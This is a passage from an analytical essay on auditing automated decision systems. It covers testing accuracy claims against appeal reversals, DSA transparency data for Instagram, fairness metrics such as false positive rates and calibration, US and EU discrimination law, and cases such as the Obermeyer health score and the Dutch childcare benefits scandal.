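| Assumption | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Every counted reversal belongs to one of the D decisions | The log includes reversals of last year's decisions, or of decisions by another part of the company |
| The operator counts each reversed decision once | A post that moderators restore twice appears as two reversals |
| The reviewer had the same evidence, rules and standard as the original decision-maker | A patient sends a missing scan, the rules change, or reviewers restore a post whenever they are in doubt |
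| A reversal identifies a real error | A reviewer misreads the rules and grants a bad appeal |
| The operator set the budget in advance, for this group of decisions | The budget was a long-run average or an aspiration, or the operator chose it after seeing the results |

The first failure can cause a false alarm. A company might make 1,000,000 decisions one year and only 100,000 the next. If it then receives 5,000 late reversals of the first year's decisions and divides them by the second year's total, its error rate will appear to be at least 5%, even if every decision in the second year was right. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation for any positive result, and they would check for them first. Tracing each reversal back to its original decision fixes the mismatch. An operator that can't do this doesn't know which decisions its published accuracy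 figure describes.

New evidence matters more for insurers than for social media companies, because doctors may send missing documents with an appeal. If the standard on appeal is more lenient, a reversal shows only that the case was doubtful. An evaluator should remove such reversals from the count or allow for them in e. If they are the normal result of appeals, the test does not apply.

The last assumption determines what a positive result proves. A positive result refutes an operator's promise that the error rate would be below 3% for this half-year, but one bad half-year doesn't refute a promise of 3% on average over many years.

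### Bounds on the Medicare denials

The 2024 counts for Medicare Advantage come without an error budget, but they still limit what the error rate could have been. Patients appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers upheld 19.3% of those they reconsidered. Assume that every reversal corrected a real error and that every denial upheld on appeal was correct. Then

lowest possible error rate = share of denials reversed ≈ 9.3%

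highest possible error rate = 1 − 0.115 × 0.193 ≈ 97.8%

The error rate is lowest if every unappealed denial was correct and highest if every one was wrong. Neither is plausible, but the appeal counts alone cannot narrow the range, which is 88.5 percentage points wide because patients never appealed 88.5% of denials.

The minimum and maximum both depend on the assumptions. If half of the reversals were due to documents missing from the original request, as the insurers' trade association might argue, the minimum would fall to about 4.6%. If insurers wrongly upheld some denials on appeal, the maximum would rise above 97.8%.

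An error budget would make the lower figure more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that insurers had promised to keep wrong denials below 5%. The 2024 counts would show that they broke that promise unless at least 46% of the reversed denials were not real errors. Insurers could still dispute the finding, but they would have to say how many reversals were due to paperwork.

### When the test finds nothing

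The test can prove that an error rate is too high, but a result below the budget does not show that the operator met its target. The operator may have made few errors, people may not have appealed, or reviewers may have rejected good appeals.

Sometimes a test based on reversed decisions could not have disproved the claim of accuracy. If a platform allows appeals against only 2% of its removals, its reversals cannot exceed a 3% error budget even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues would label such a result "uninformative" rather than "no finding", and they want evaluators to set the dividing line between the two before seeing the data. They also point out that a generous error budget makes more results uninformative, so choosing one is a less attractive way to look good.

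The arithmetic minimum is weak, however, because it depends on how many people are allowed to appeal rather than how many do. Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients appealed 1.6% of their denials in 2024. Even if every denial had been open to appeal and patients had won every appeal they made, Kaiser could not have exceeded a 3% budget. Evaluators would need a stricter threshold based on actual appeals.

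The test also gives platforms an incentive to reduce reversals without making fewer mistakes. The platform with 47,000 reversals could pass by rejecting 17,000 valid appeals, which would bring its reversals down to exactly 3% of removals but leave another 17,000 people without posts that broke no rule. It could also pass by making the appeal form harder to find. A fall in reversals is therefore not evidence of improvement until someone explains why it happened, and the paper argues that outsiders should set the rules for counting and granting appeals in advance. The test also gives less protection to groups who appeal less, and it cannot detect discrimination.

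### Comparing reversals with an audit

Many operators also audit their decisions. Experts re-examine a random sample, estimate the error rate and calculate a confidence interval around it. The top of that interval gives an upper limit, U, on the number of wrong decisions. U is designed so that the true number exceeds it in at most, say, 2.5% of audits.

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that raises an alarm when the minimum from appeals is greater than the maximum from the audit, that is, when (1 − e)R > U. They then found that this check can't measure quality. The minimum from appeals never exceeds F, the true number of wrong decisions, so the alarm can go off only if F is also greater than U, which means that the audit's limit was too low. A sound audit makes that mistake at most 2.5% of the time, however many wrong decisions the system makes.

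Suppose that a platform's wrong removals rise from 20,000 to 100,000 out of a million, and that a sound audit raises its upper limit from 25,000 to 108,000. Reversals reach 47,000. They are well above a 3% budget but far below the audit's new limit, so the alarm stays silent during a fivefold increase in errors. (These figures are invented.)

If the alarm goes off, the likely causes are an unrepresentative audit sample, mismatched records or bad luck. The alarm is therefore useful for checking the measurement, but to judge quality, an evaluator should compare the audit's result directly with the error budget. Unlike the record of reversals, the audit also covers decisions that nobody appealed.

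Audits can also share the faults of the system they check. If the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the auditors will miss the errors and the reviewers will reject valid appeals, so the audit and appeal figures will both look good.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which mostly hears disputes over disability compensation for former members of the US armed forces, shows how an internal audit can fail. For almost 15 years, a team of attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions and wrote to the judges about legal errors so that they could correct them before issuing the decision. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in the review. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the higher court should have sent fewer of them back.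 *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases and found no appreciable effect on either outcome.

Meanwhile, the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91% to 95%. Yet when the reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure comes from *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Ho is a senior fellow.

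These two figures can both be true, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The reversal bound shows when they would conflict. If 94% of decisions are accurate, 6% are wrong. If the court sends back three-quarters of the decisions it reviews, the accuracy claim fails once veterans appeal more than 8% of all decisions, since 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06. But this calculation assumes that the court and the Board's reviewers defined errors the same way, and they clearly did not. The reviewers used an extremely forgiving standard. Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to report. The Board's judges were human, but a company that audits its own software has the same reason to be forgiving.

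### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more of the necessary data than most laws. Four of its articles matter here:

- Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including the complaints they receive and what they decide. If they use automated tools, they must give indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate.
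- Article 20 gives users six months to challenge a decision through the platform's internal complaint system.
- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform.
- Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language.

According to the European Commission's February press release, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had contested about 165 million decisions through the internal route since the law took effect, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures combine many platforms and kinds of decision, and the press release doesn't give the number of decisions that users could have contested, so nobody can use them to test a particular platform's claim of accuracy.

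The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and harmful posts left up on six platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute this far are even less typical than those who complain to the platform. But where the platform had already rejected a complaint, these results suggest that its reviewers uphold some wrong decisions. The reversal count misses those errors, so it is too low but still sets a valid minimum. The 52% can't be used to estimate e, because e concerns appeals that the platform granted.

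As Agarwal and colleagues show, the DSA makes platforms disclose how accurate their tools were but doesn't make them declare a target beforehand, so the reported accuracy can't fall short of one. Under newer reporting templates, platforms report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct), recall (the share of violating posts that the platform removed) and the method of calculation, but each platform still decides what "accuracy" means.

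One permitted definition of accuracy is the share of decisions that nobody overturned. Reversals cannot test an accuracy figure defined this way, because the figure is calculated from them, and a platform can improve it by granting fewer appeals. Meta uses a similar measure. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, uses an "automation overturn rate" as its accuracy indicator. This is the percentage of automatically removed content that the company later restored. Meta acknowledges in the report that some restorations do not correct errors and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

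Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms set a precision and recall target independently of complaints and publish it in advance. They note that a sensible company would promise very little, so they would require it to publish the target its managers use internally and its reasons for any change. That would help, though an outsider would have trouble checking which target the managers really use. The company would also have to commit at the same time to which decisions the target covers, because it could otherwise change them later.

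### Testing Instagram's figures

The data in Instagram's report are close enough to what a test requires to show how one would work. The report lists 14,311,501 removals of ordinary (non-advertising) posts and comments, 1,494,708 complaints about removals and 559,393 restorations after a complaint. These figures give an appeal rate of 10.4%, an overturn rate of 37.4% of complaints and a share reversed of 3.9% of all removals.

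This 3.9% is not a valid minimum for the error rate because, as Meta notes, some restorations follow complaints from earlier periods, which violates the first assumption. The average also hides large differences between types of content. Spam accounts for nearly half of the removals, and Meta restored fewer than 1% of those after complaints. For nudity and sexual activity, restorations came to 12.7% of removals. The test therefore needs a narrowly defined group of decisions.

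The automation overturn rate is better suited to the test, because it follows content removed between January and June and counts restorations up to the end of July. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Instagram posts it ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. If Meta had declared a 3% error budget for automated removals in Danish, it would have exceeded that budget unless about 86% of the restorations did not correct errors. That is a large share, but rule changes might account for part of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions that in January the company announced steps to allow more speech, and any posts restored because the rules had changed would not count as errors.

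All 24 language rates are above the combined rate of 4.1%, so the two sets of figures must cover different kinds of content. This problem is common in these reports. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's first four DSA reports with each other and with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision and its reason.

The first check was whether the categories in each report add up to the total. In the first report, about 71 million of 76 million removals belonged to no listed category. This gap is less alarming given that the total explicitly includes "other violations" and the report had no category for spam, which accounted for almost 30 million removals in the next report. But a reader can't test the accuracy of removals without knowing what they were for.

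The comparison with the database is more troubling:

| Instagram report | Account terminations in the report | Account terminations in the EU database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the reports count "terminations" while the database entries often refer to "restrictions", but the gap changes direction in the fourth report. The gap could decide the outcome of a test. If Instagram had reversed 500,000 terminations in the third period (an invented number), the share reversed would be 2.8% using the report's total and 4.0% using the database's. With a 3% budget, the test would show that the company missed its target if it used the database's total, but not if it used the report's.

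Comparing companies is also difficult. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an automation overturn rate of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. Instagram's rate depends on who complains, but TikTok's may not, so these figures don't show that TikTok's tools made fewer mistakes.

These reports predate the common templates, which should make the categories easier to compare. The first reports to use the templates were due at the end of February 2026 and cover the period from July 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). Independent auditors, whom the DSA also requires, are responsible for checking whether the numbers are right. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in how the audits treated AI systems. They suggest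 that auditors create simulated users and record how a platform's algorithms respond to them.

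## Measuring effects on minority groups

An operator can keep its overall error rate within budget while making far more mistakes about a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. The majority, 95% of the people, has an error rate of 1.5%, and the minority has an error rate of 11.5%:

0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 11.5% = 2.0%

The minority makes up 5% of the people, but 575 of the 2,000 errors affect its members. The system meets an overall error limit of 3%, although its error rate for the minority is almost four times that. The overall rate can fall while the minority's rate rises. If the majority's rate fell to 1% and the minority's rose to 18%, the overall rate would drop to 1.85%.

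An evaluator can avoid this by calculating error rates separately for each group. But there are several kinds of error rate, and they usually cannot all be equal across groups at once.

### Rates to compare

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a favourable decision, such as a job interview. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7.

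Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several agencies adopted in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools.

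The ratio can miss a large difference when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. In the opening example, 98.5% of the majority and 88.5% of the minority receive a correct decision. Their ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths, yet the minority's error rate is more than seven times the majority's.

Selection rates also leave out whether the decisions were right. For a system that flags people, say for suspected benefit fraud, an evaluator who knows the truth about each person can calculate three more rates:

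- False positive rate (FPR): among people who should not be flagged, the share the system flags.
- False negative rate (FNR): among people who should be flagged, the share the system misses.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision: the share of flags that are correct.

The false positive rate (FPR) is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value (PPV). An FPR of 5% means that 5% of innocent people are flagged, while a PPV of 60% means that 40% of flagged people are innocent.

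### Why the rates conflict

A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, shows how two measures of fairness can conflict. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that making the ratings equally reliable for both races made unequal error rates unavoidable.

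Her argument needs only a few steps. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who should be flagged. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who should not be flagged gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the system's flags are all correct or all wrong. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 900 people.

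| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who should be flagged | 90 (10%) | 180 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 63 | 126 |
| Wrong flags | 42 | 84 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| FPR | 42 / 810 = 5.2% | 84 / 720 = 11.7% |

Group B has twice as many correct flags as Group A. If the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, is equal for both groups, Group B also has twice as many wrong flags. Group B has fewer innocent people, so an innocent person in Group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group A.

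An operator could insist on equal false positive rates instead, but to bring group B's FPR down to 5.2% with the same PPV, the system would have to miss 69% of the people in group B whom it should flag. Chouldechova calculated a similar miss rate for COMPAS, around 70% for Black defendants who reoffended. She also found that letting the two PPVs differ slightly makes many more combinations of error rates possible. She thinks this may be the best compromise in some cases. One way to do this is to use a different cut-off score for each group, but that raises legal problems.

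Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: if the system gives some members of a group a 30% risk, about 30% of them turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are positive cases receive the same average score in both groups.
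- Balance for the negative class: people who are not positive cases also receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as much as to software, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

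Neither result justifies a gap of any particular size. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. By her formula, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, largely because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Better predictions would also shrink the gap. If the system in the table had a PPV of 90%, its false positive rates would be 0.9% and 1.9%.

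### Choosing a measure for the harm

The right measure depends on what a mistake does to someone.

| Possible harm | Rate to compare between groups |
| --- | --- |
| An innocent person faces a penalty or an investigation | FPR |
| A patient's illness goes unnoticed, or an eligible family gets no help | FNR |
| A group gets fewer jobs, homes or loans | Selection rate, then the share of qualified people turned down |
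| Officials give the same score to people with different risks | PPV or calibration |

The same risk score can harm different people depending on how it is used. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to decide who receives support rather than who receives a stricter penalty. Being flagged is then a benefit, and the people harmed are mainly those the system misses.

For penalties, she turns unequal error rates into unequal punishment. If everyone the system flags receives a penalty and nobody else does, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in the two groups is

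size of the penalty × (FPR of group B − FPR of group A)

Suppose a flag suspends someone's benefits for 26 weeks. With the false positive rates in the table, about one innocent person in nine in group B loses all 26 weeks of benefits, compared with one in nineteen in group A. The average loss among innocent people is only about 1.7 weeks higher in group B because most of them are never flagged and lose nothing.

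Selection rates are most useful when people disagree about who deserves the favourable decision, or when there is no reliable record of who does. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a suitable aim for some hiring and admissions decisions but hard to defend for predictions of reoffending. In an evaluation, I would often treat an unequal selection rate as a reason to look further, whereas unequal error rates already concern decisions known to be wrong.

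### When the records are biased

All three error rates require a record of who should have been flagged. For crime and fraud, that record usually covers only the people investigators caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

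Suppose the true fraud rate is 20% in both invented groups, but investigators discover only half of the fraud in group A and all of it in group B. The recorded base rates are then 10% and 20%. Because the true rates are equal, the mathematics doesn't require the false positive rates to differ, but an operator could cite the recorded rates to argue that it does. The system wrongly flags at most 42 of the 720 people in group A who are actually innocent, or 5.8%, compared with 11.7% of the innocent people in group B.

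Unequal enforcement can also sustain itself. If the agency investigates only people the system flags, it will find more fraud in group B, and those findings will seem to justify flagging more of group B next year. The agency can prevent this by investigating a random sample of each group with equal care, regardless of score. Doing so costs money and subjects some innocent people to investigation, but without it, any difference in the groups' recorded fraud rates will partly reflect where the agency has looked.

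The objection is weaker where the record doesn't depend on who was under suspicion. For example, a hospital that gives every patient in a study the same confirmatory test will have a fairly trustworthy base rate for the disease.

### Who gets mistakes corrected

Equal error rates can still leave one group worse off, because people differ in their ability to appeal. Suppose a system wrongs 5% of the people in each of two groups. In one group, 40% of those people appeal successfully, and in the other only 10% do:

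5% × (1 − 0.40) = 3.0% remain wronged

5% × (1 − 0.10) = 4.5% remain wronged

The second group ends up with 50% more uncorrected errors than the first. To lower the second group's rate of uncorrected errors to 3.0% without improving its access to appeals, the operator would have to cut that group's original error rate to 3.3%.

An evaluator who looked only at reversals would draw the opposite conclusion. Reviewers reverse decisions for 2% of people in the first group and 0.5% in the second, so the second group appears to suffer a quarter as many errors. Because reversals can mislead in this way, Agarwal and colleagues want operators to report what share of decisions people can appeal at all, so that unequal protection is visible.

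A comparison between groups should take a random sample of decisions from each group, including decisions nobody appealed, and track the wrongful ones to their final outcome. It should also measure how long any remedy took, because a family may go ten months without benefits before winning them back.

### Small groups

A minority's error rate is harder to measure simply because there are fewer people to count. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of people needed in each group is

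n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 435

An expert must know or establish the correct decision for each person in the sample. If the minority is 5% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 8,700 people to include 435 of its members. Sampling the minority more heavily requires far fewer people.

With only 100 people in each group, the test would miss this doubling of the error rate almost three times out of four, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the groups have equal error rates. Confidence intervals show how large the uncertainty is. If an evaluator checks 30 decisions about a group and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

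Small numbers can also create false alarms. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the adverse impact ratio is 0.6. Hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, a simulation study, found that the rule often indicated adverse impact even when the groups did not differ. Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of these false alarms. But for a small group, the test will also miss many real differences, so an evaluator needs to decide which mistake is worse.

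Effects are harder to measure when people belong to several groups at once. A system might make errors for 8% of white men, 2% of white women, 2% of Black men and 8% of Black women. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 5% for men, women, Black people and white people alike, and the gap appears only when the results are broken down by race and gender together.

But the number of combinations grows quickly. Six ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability produce 96. With 435 people in each, the evaluator needs almost 42,000 people, and 96 separate tests would produce about five false alarms by chance. A sensible evaluator names the combinations most likely to suffer harm before seeing the results, and treats any other finding as a lead to check on new data.

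### Missing and inferred data

Many operators cannot compare outcomes between groups because they don't know people's ethnicity or whether they have a disability. When operators ask, some people decline to answer, and those people may differ from the people who answer. Disability is especially hard to record because it can change over time. A single category also combines blind people, who may be unable to use an online form, with people whose chronic illness the form doesn't mention.

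Some evaluators guess group membership instead, often from names and addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. In the earlier example, the minority's error rate was 11.5%. If a tool correctly labels 80% of minority members but also mislabels 3% of the majority as minority, more than 40% of the people it labels as minority actually belong to the majority, because the majority is so much larger. The minority's measured error rate then falls to 7.3%.

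This calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to how the system treats people. If the system itself responds to names, minority members with unusual names may suffer more errors and also be easier to classify correctly with the tool. The measured gap could then be too large. An evaluator can check by asking a sample of people how they identify and comparing their answers with the tool's guesses.

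Demographic data on job applicants may become scarcer in the United States. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to drop the guidelines' requirement that employers keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. That proposal is at an early stage. According to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the EEOC has also voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce.

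### US law and the federal retreat

American lawyers use "disparate impact" for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, and "disparate treatment" for intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer had required a certain level of education or a test result for work in its best-paid departments, which the Court held unlawful because of the effect on racial minorities. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

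The federal government began to abandon the doctrine on April 23, 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on unequal effects, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. The people who had complained could still sue.

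In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for effects alone. Under its reading of Title VII, the law prohibits only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. CBS News points out that the opinion does not have the legal weight of a court ruling.

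On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November. On October 28 it withdrew its guidance on criminal background checks. But Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) notes that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain law and that private plaintiffs can still use them. Job applicants are doing so in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over AI screening tools.

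People have fewer options when the harm comes from an organisation that receives federal money, such as a state benefits agency. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for these organisations in December 2025, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) reports. Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes similar rules from the Transportation and Labor departments in June and July 2026, and the Education Department followed later in July. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the law behind these rules, so they would need to prove intentional discrimination or rely on state law.

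The law on lending and housing is less settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) also reports that a federal appeals court had recently let a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union proceed. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts. An applicant refused a tenancy could still rely on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognises disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

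The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could also affect employment law.

### EU law and sensitive data

EU law still prohibits unequal effects even when they are unintended, and calls them indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits apparently neutral rules and practices that put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. The directive sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths. It covers work, education, social protection and publicly available goods and services, including housing. For disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, the corresponding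 directive covers only employment and training.

Testing for indirect discrimination often requires data that organisations may not freely use. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess eligibility for public benefits. Article 10(5) allows a system's provider to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

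The original exception is better suited to testing during development than to measuring outcomes. It applies to the company that provides a system, but the employer or agency that uses the system usually holds the records of who was refused and who appealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category.

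### Wrongs in themselves or evidence of a wrong

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about what an unequal effect proves. The Office of Legal Counsel treats it as possible evidence of hidden intent. If an employer uses a test unrelated to the job and it excludes mostly Black applicants, the employer may have chosen it to exclude them. But if the test measures something the job requires, the difference in results is not wrong in itself. VerBruggen (2026) defends this view in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that groups often differ in average performance, so liability for unequal effects gives employers a reason to choose by race to avoid lawsuits. That would conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Justice Scalia predicted years ago that this conflict "will be waged sooner or later", as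 quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a group of former EEOC leaders rejects the opinion, arguing that it ignores the text of Title VII, which Congress never limited to intentional discrimination. A moral argument for their position is that a person who loses a job because of an irrelevant test suffers the same loss whether or not the employer intended it, and that an employer that knows about the effect and could easily avoid it has some responsibility for it.

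Both sides can overstate the difference. Disparate-impact law has allowed some unequal effects, because employers can justify their practices. Inequality also isn't the whole problem, since an operator could close the gap in the opening example by making more mistakes about the majority until everyone's error rate was 11.5%, which wouldn't help anyone in the minority. The more practical disagreement is over who must explain an unequal effect and how good the explanation has to be. The older approach required employers to show business necessity, while the Office of Legal Counsel's approach starts with a presumption in favour of tests and background checks.

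Software makes it harder to rely on intent, because a hiring model can learn to disadvantage minority applicants without anyone wanting it to. VerBruggen accepts that such bias doesn't fit neatly into the idea of intentional discrimination, so he would pair any cut in disparate-impact liability with a separate rule for algorithms. A challenger would have to show that the algorithm relies on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it distorts job-related factors into proxies for race or another protected characteristic. Employers would have to use systems that people can audit and understand, and would get some protection from lawsuits if they audited them in advance.

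This is a reasonable middle position, but it still requires group data. An auditor must know the race of at least some applicants to show that a factor has become a stand-in for race, and so must an investigator who uses unequal effects only as evidence of intent. If employers stop collecting these data, both the broad and the narrow theories of discrimination will be harder to apply.

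## Unequal effects found in systems in use

To compare a system's errors between groups, an evaluator needs to know whom it flagged, which group each person belonged to and whether the flag was right. Operators usually have this information but seldom publish it. In five well-known cases, researchers, regulators, journalists or the operators themselves made at least some of it public.

### A health score that predicted spending

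Many US health organisations use a risk score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. A sick patient whose score is too low can miss out on that help. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used commercial score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that organisations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

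The score used health care spending as a stand-in for illness. But less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, probably because Black patients have less access to care, so the score made them look healthier than they were. It predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so a developer who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

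The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports their finding that removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients near the cut-off with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill.

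Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so the score selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate for white patients. An evaluator who applied the four-fifths rule to these selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the score favoured Black patients, because their disadvantage appears only when the evaluator also accounts for how much sicker they were.

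*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It also notes their warning that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre and might not apply elsewhere.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare allowance its staff should check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used an applicant's nationality, Dutch or not, as a risk indicator. The authority called this unlawful and discriminatory. It based its finding on the model's inputs and didn't need to compare error rates. The finding therefore doesn't show how many families the model wrongly selected.

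Selected families faced further harm because staff could demand the return of a whole year's allowance over a minor fault, such as a missing document. Many fell deep into debt. Human review before action, which is often cited in defence of risk models, gave these families little protection because the staff applied harsh rules. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment demands until 2019, so the share of decisions overturned in those years would have made the tax office look far more accurate than it was.

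A parliamentary committee titled its 2020 report on the scandal *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned in January 2021. *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter from the finance ministry to the Dutch senate, uses the same words for what the state did to the families.

By the end of 2025, the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who had applied for compensation, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Answers to questions from the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), give the payments so far:

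- About 60% of recognised victims received €30,000, the minimum.
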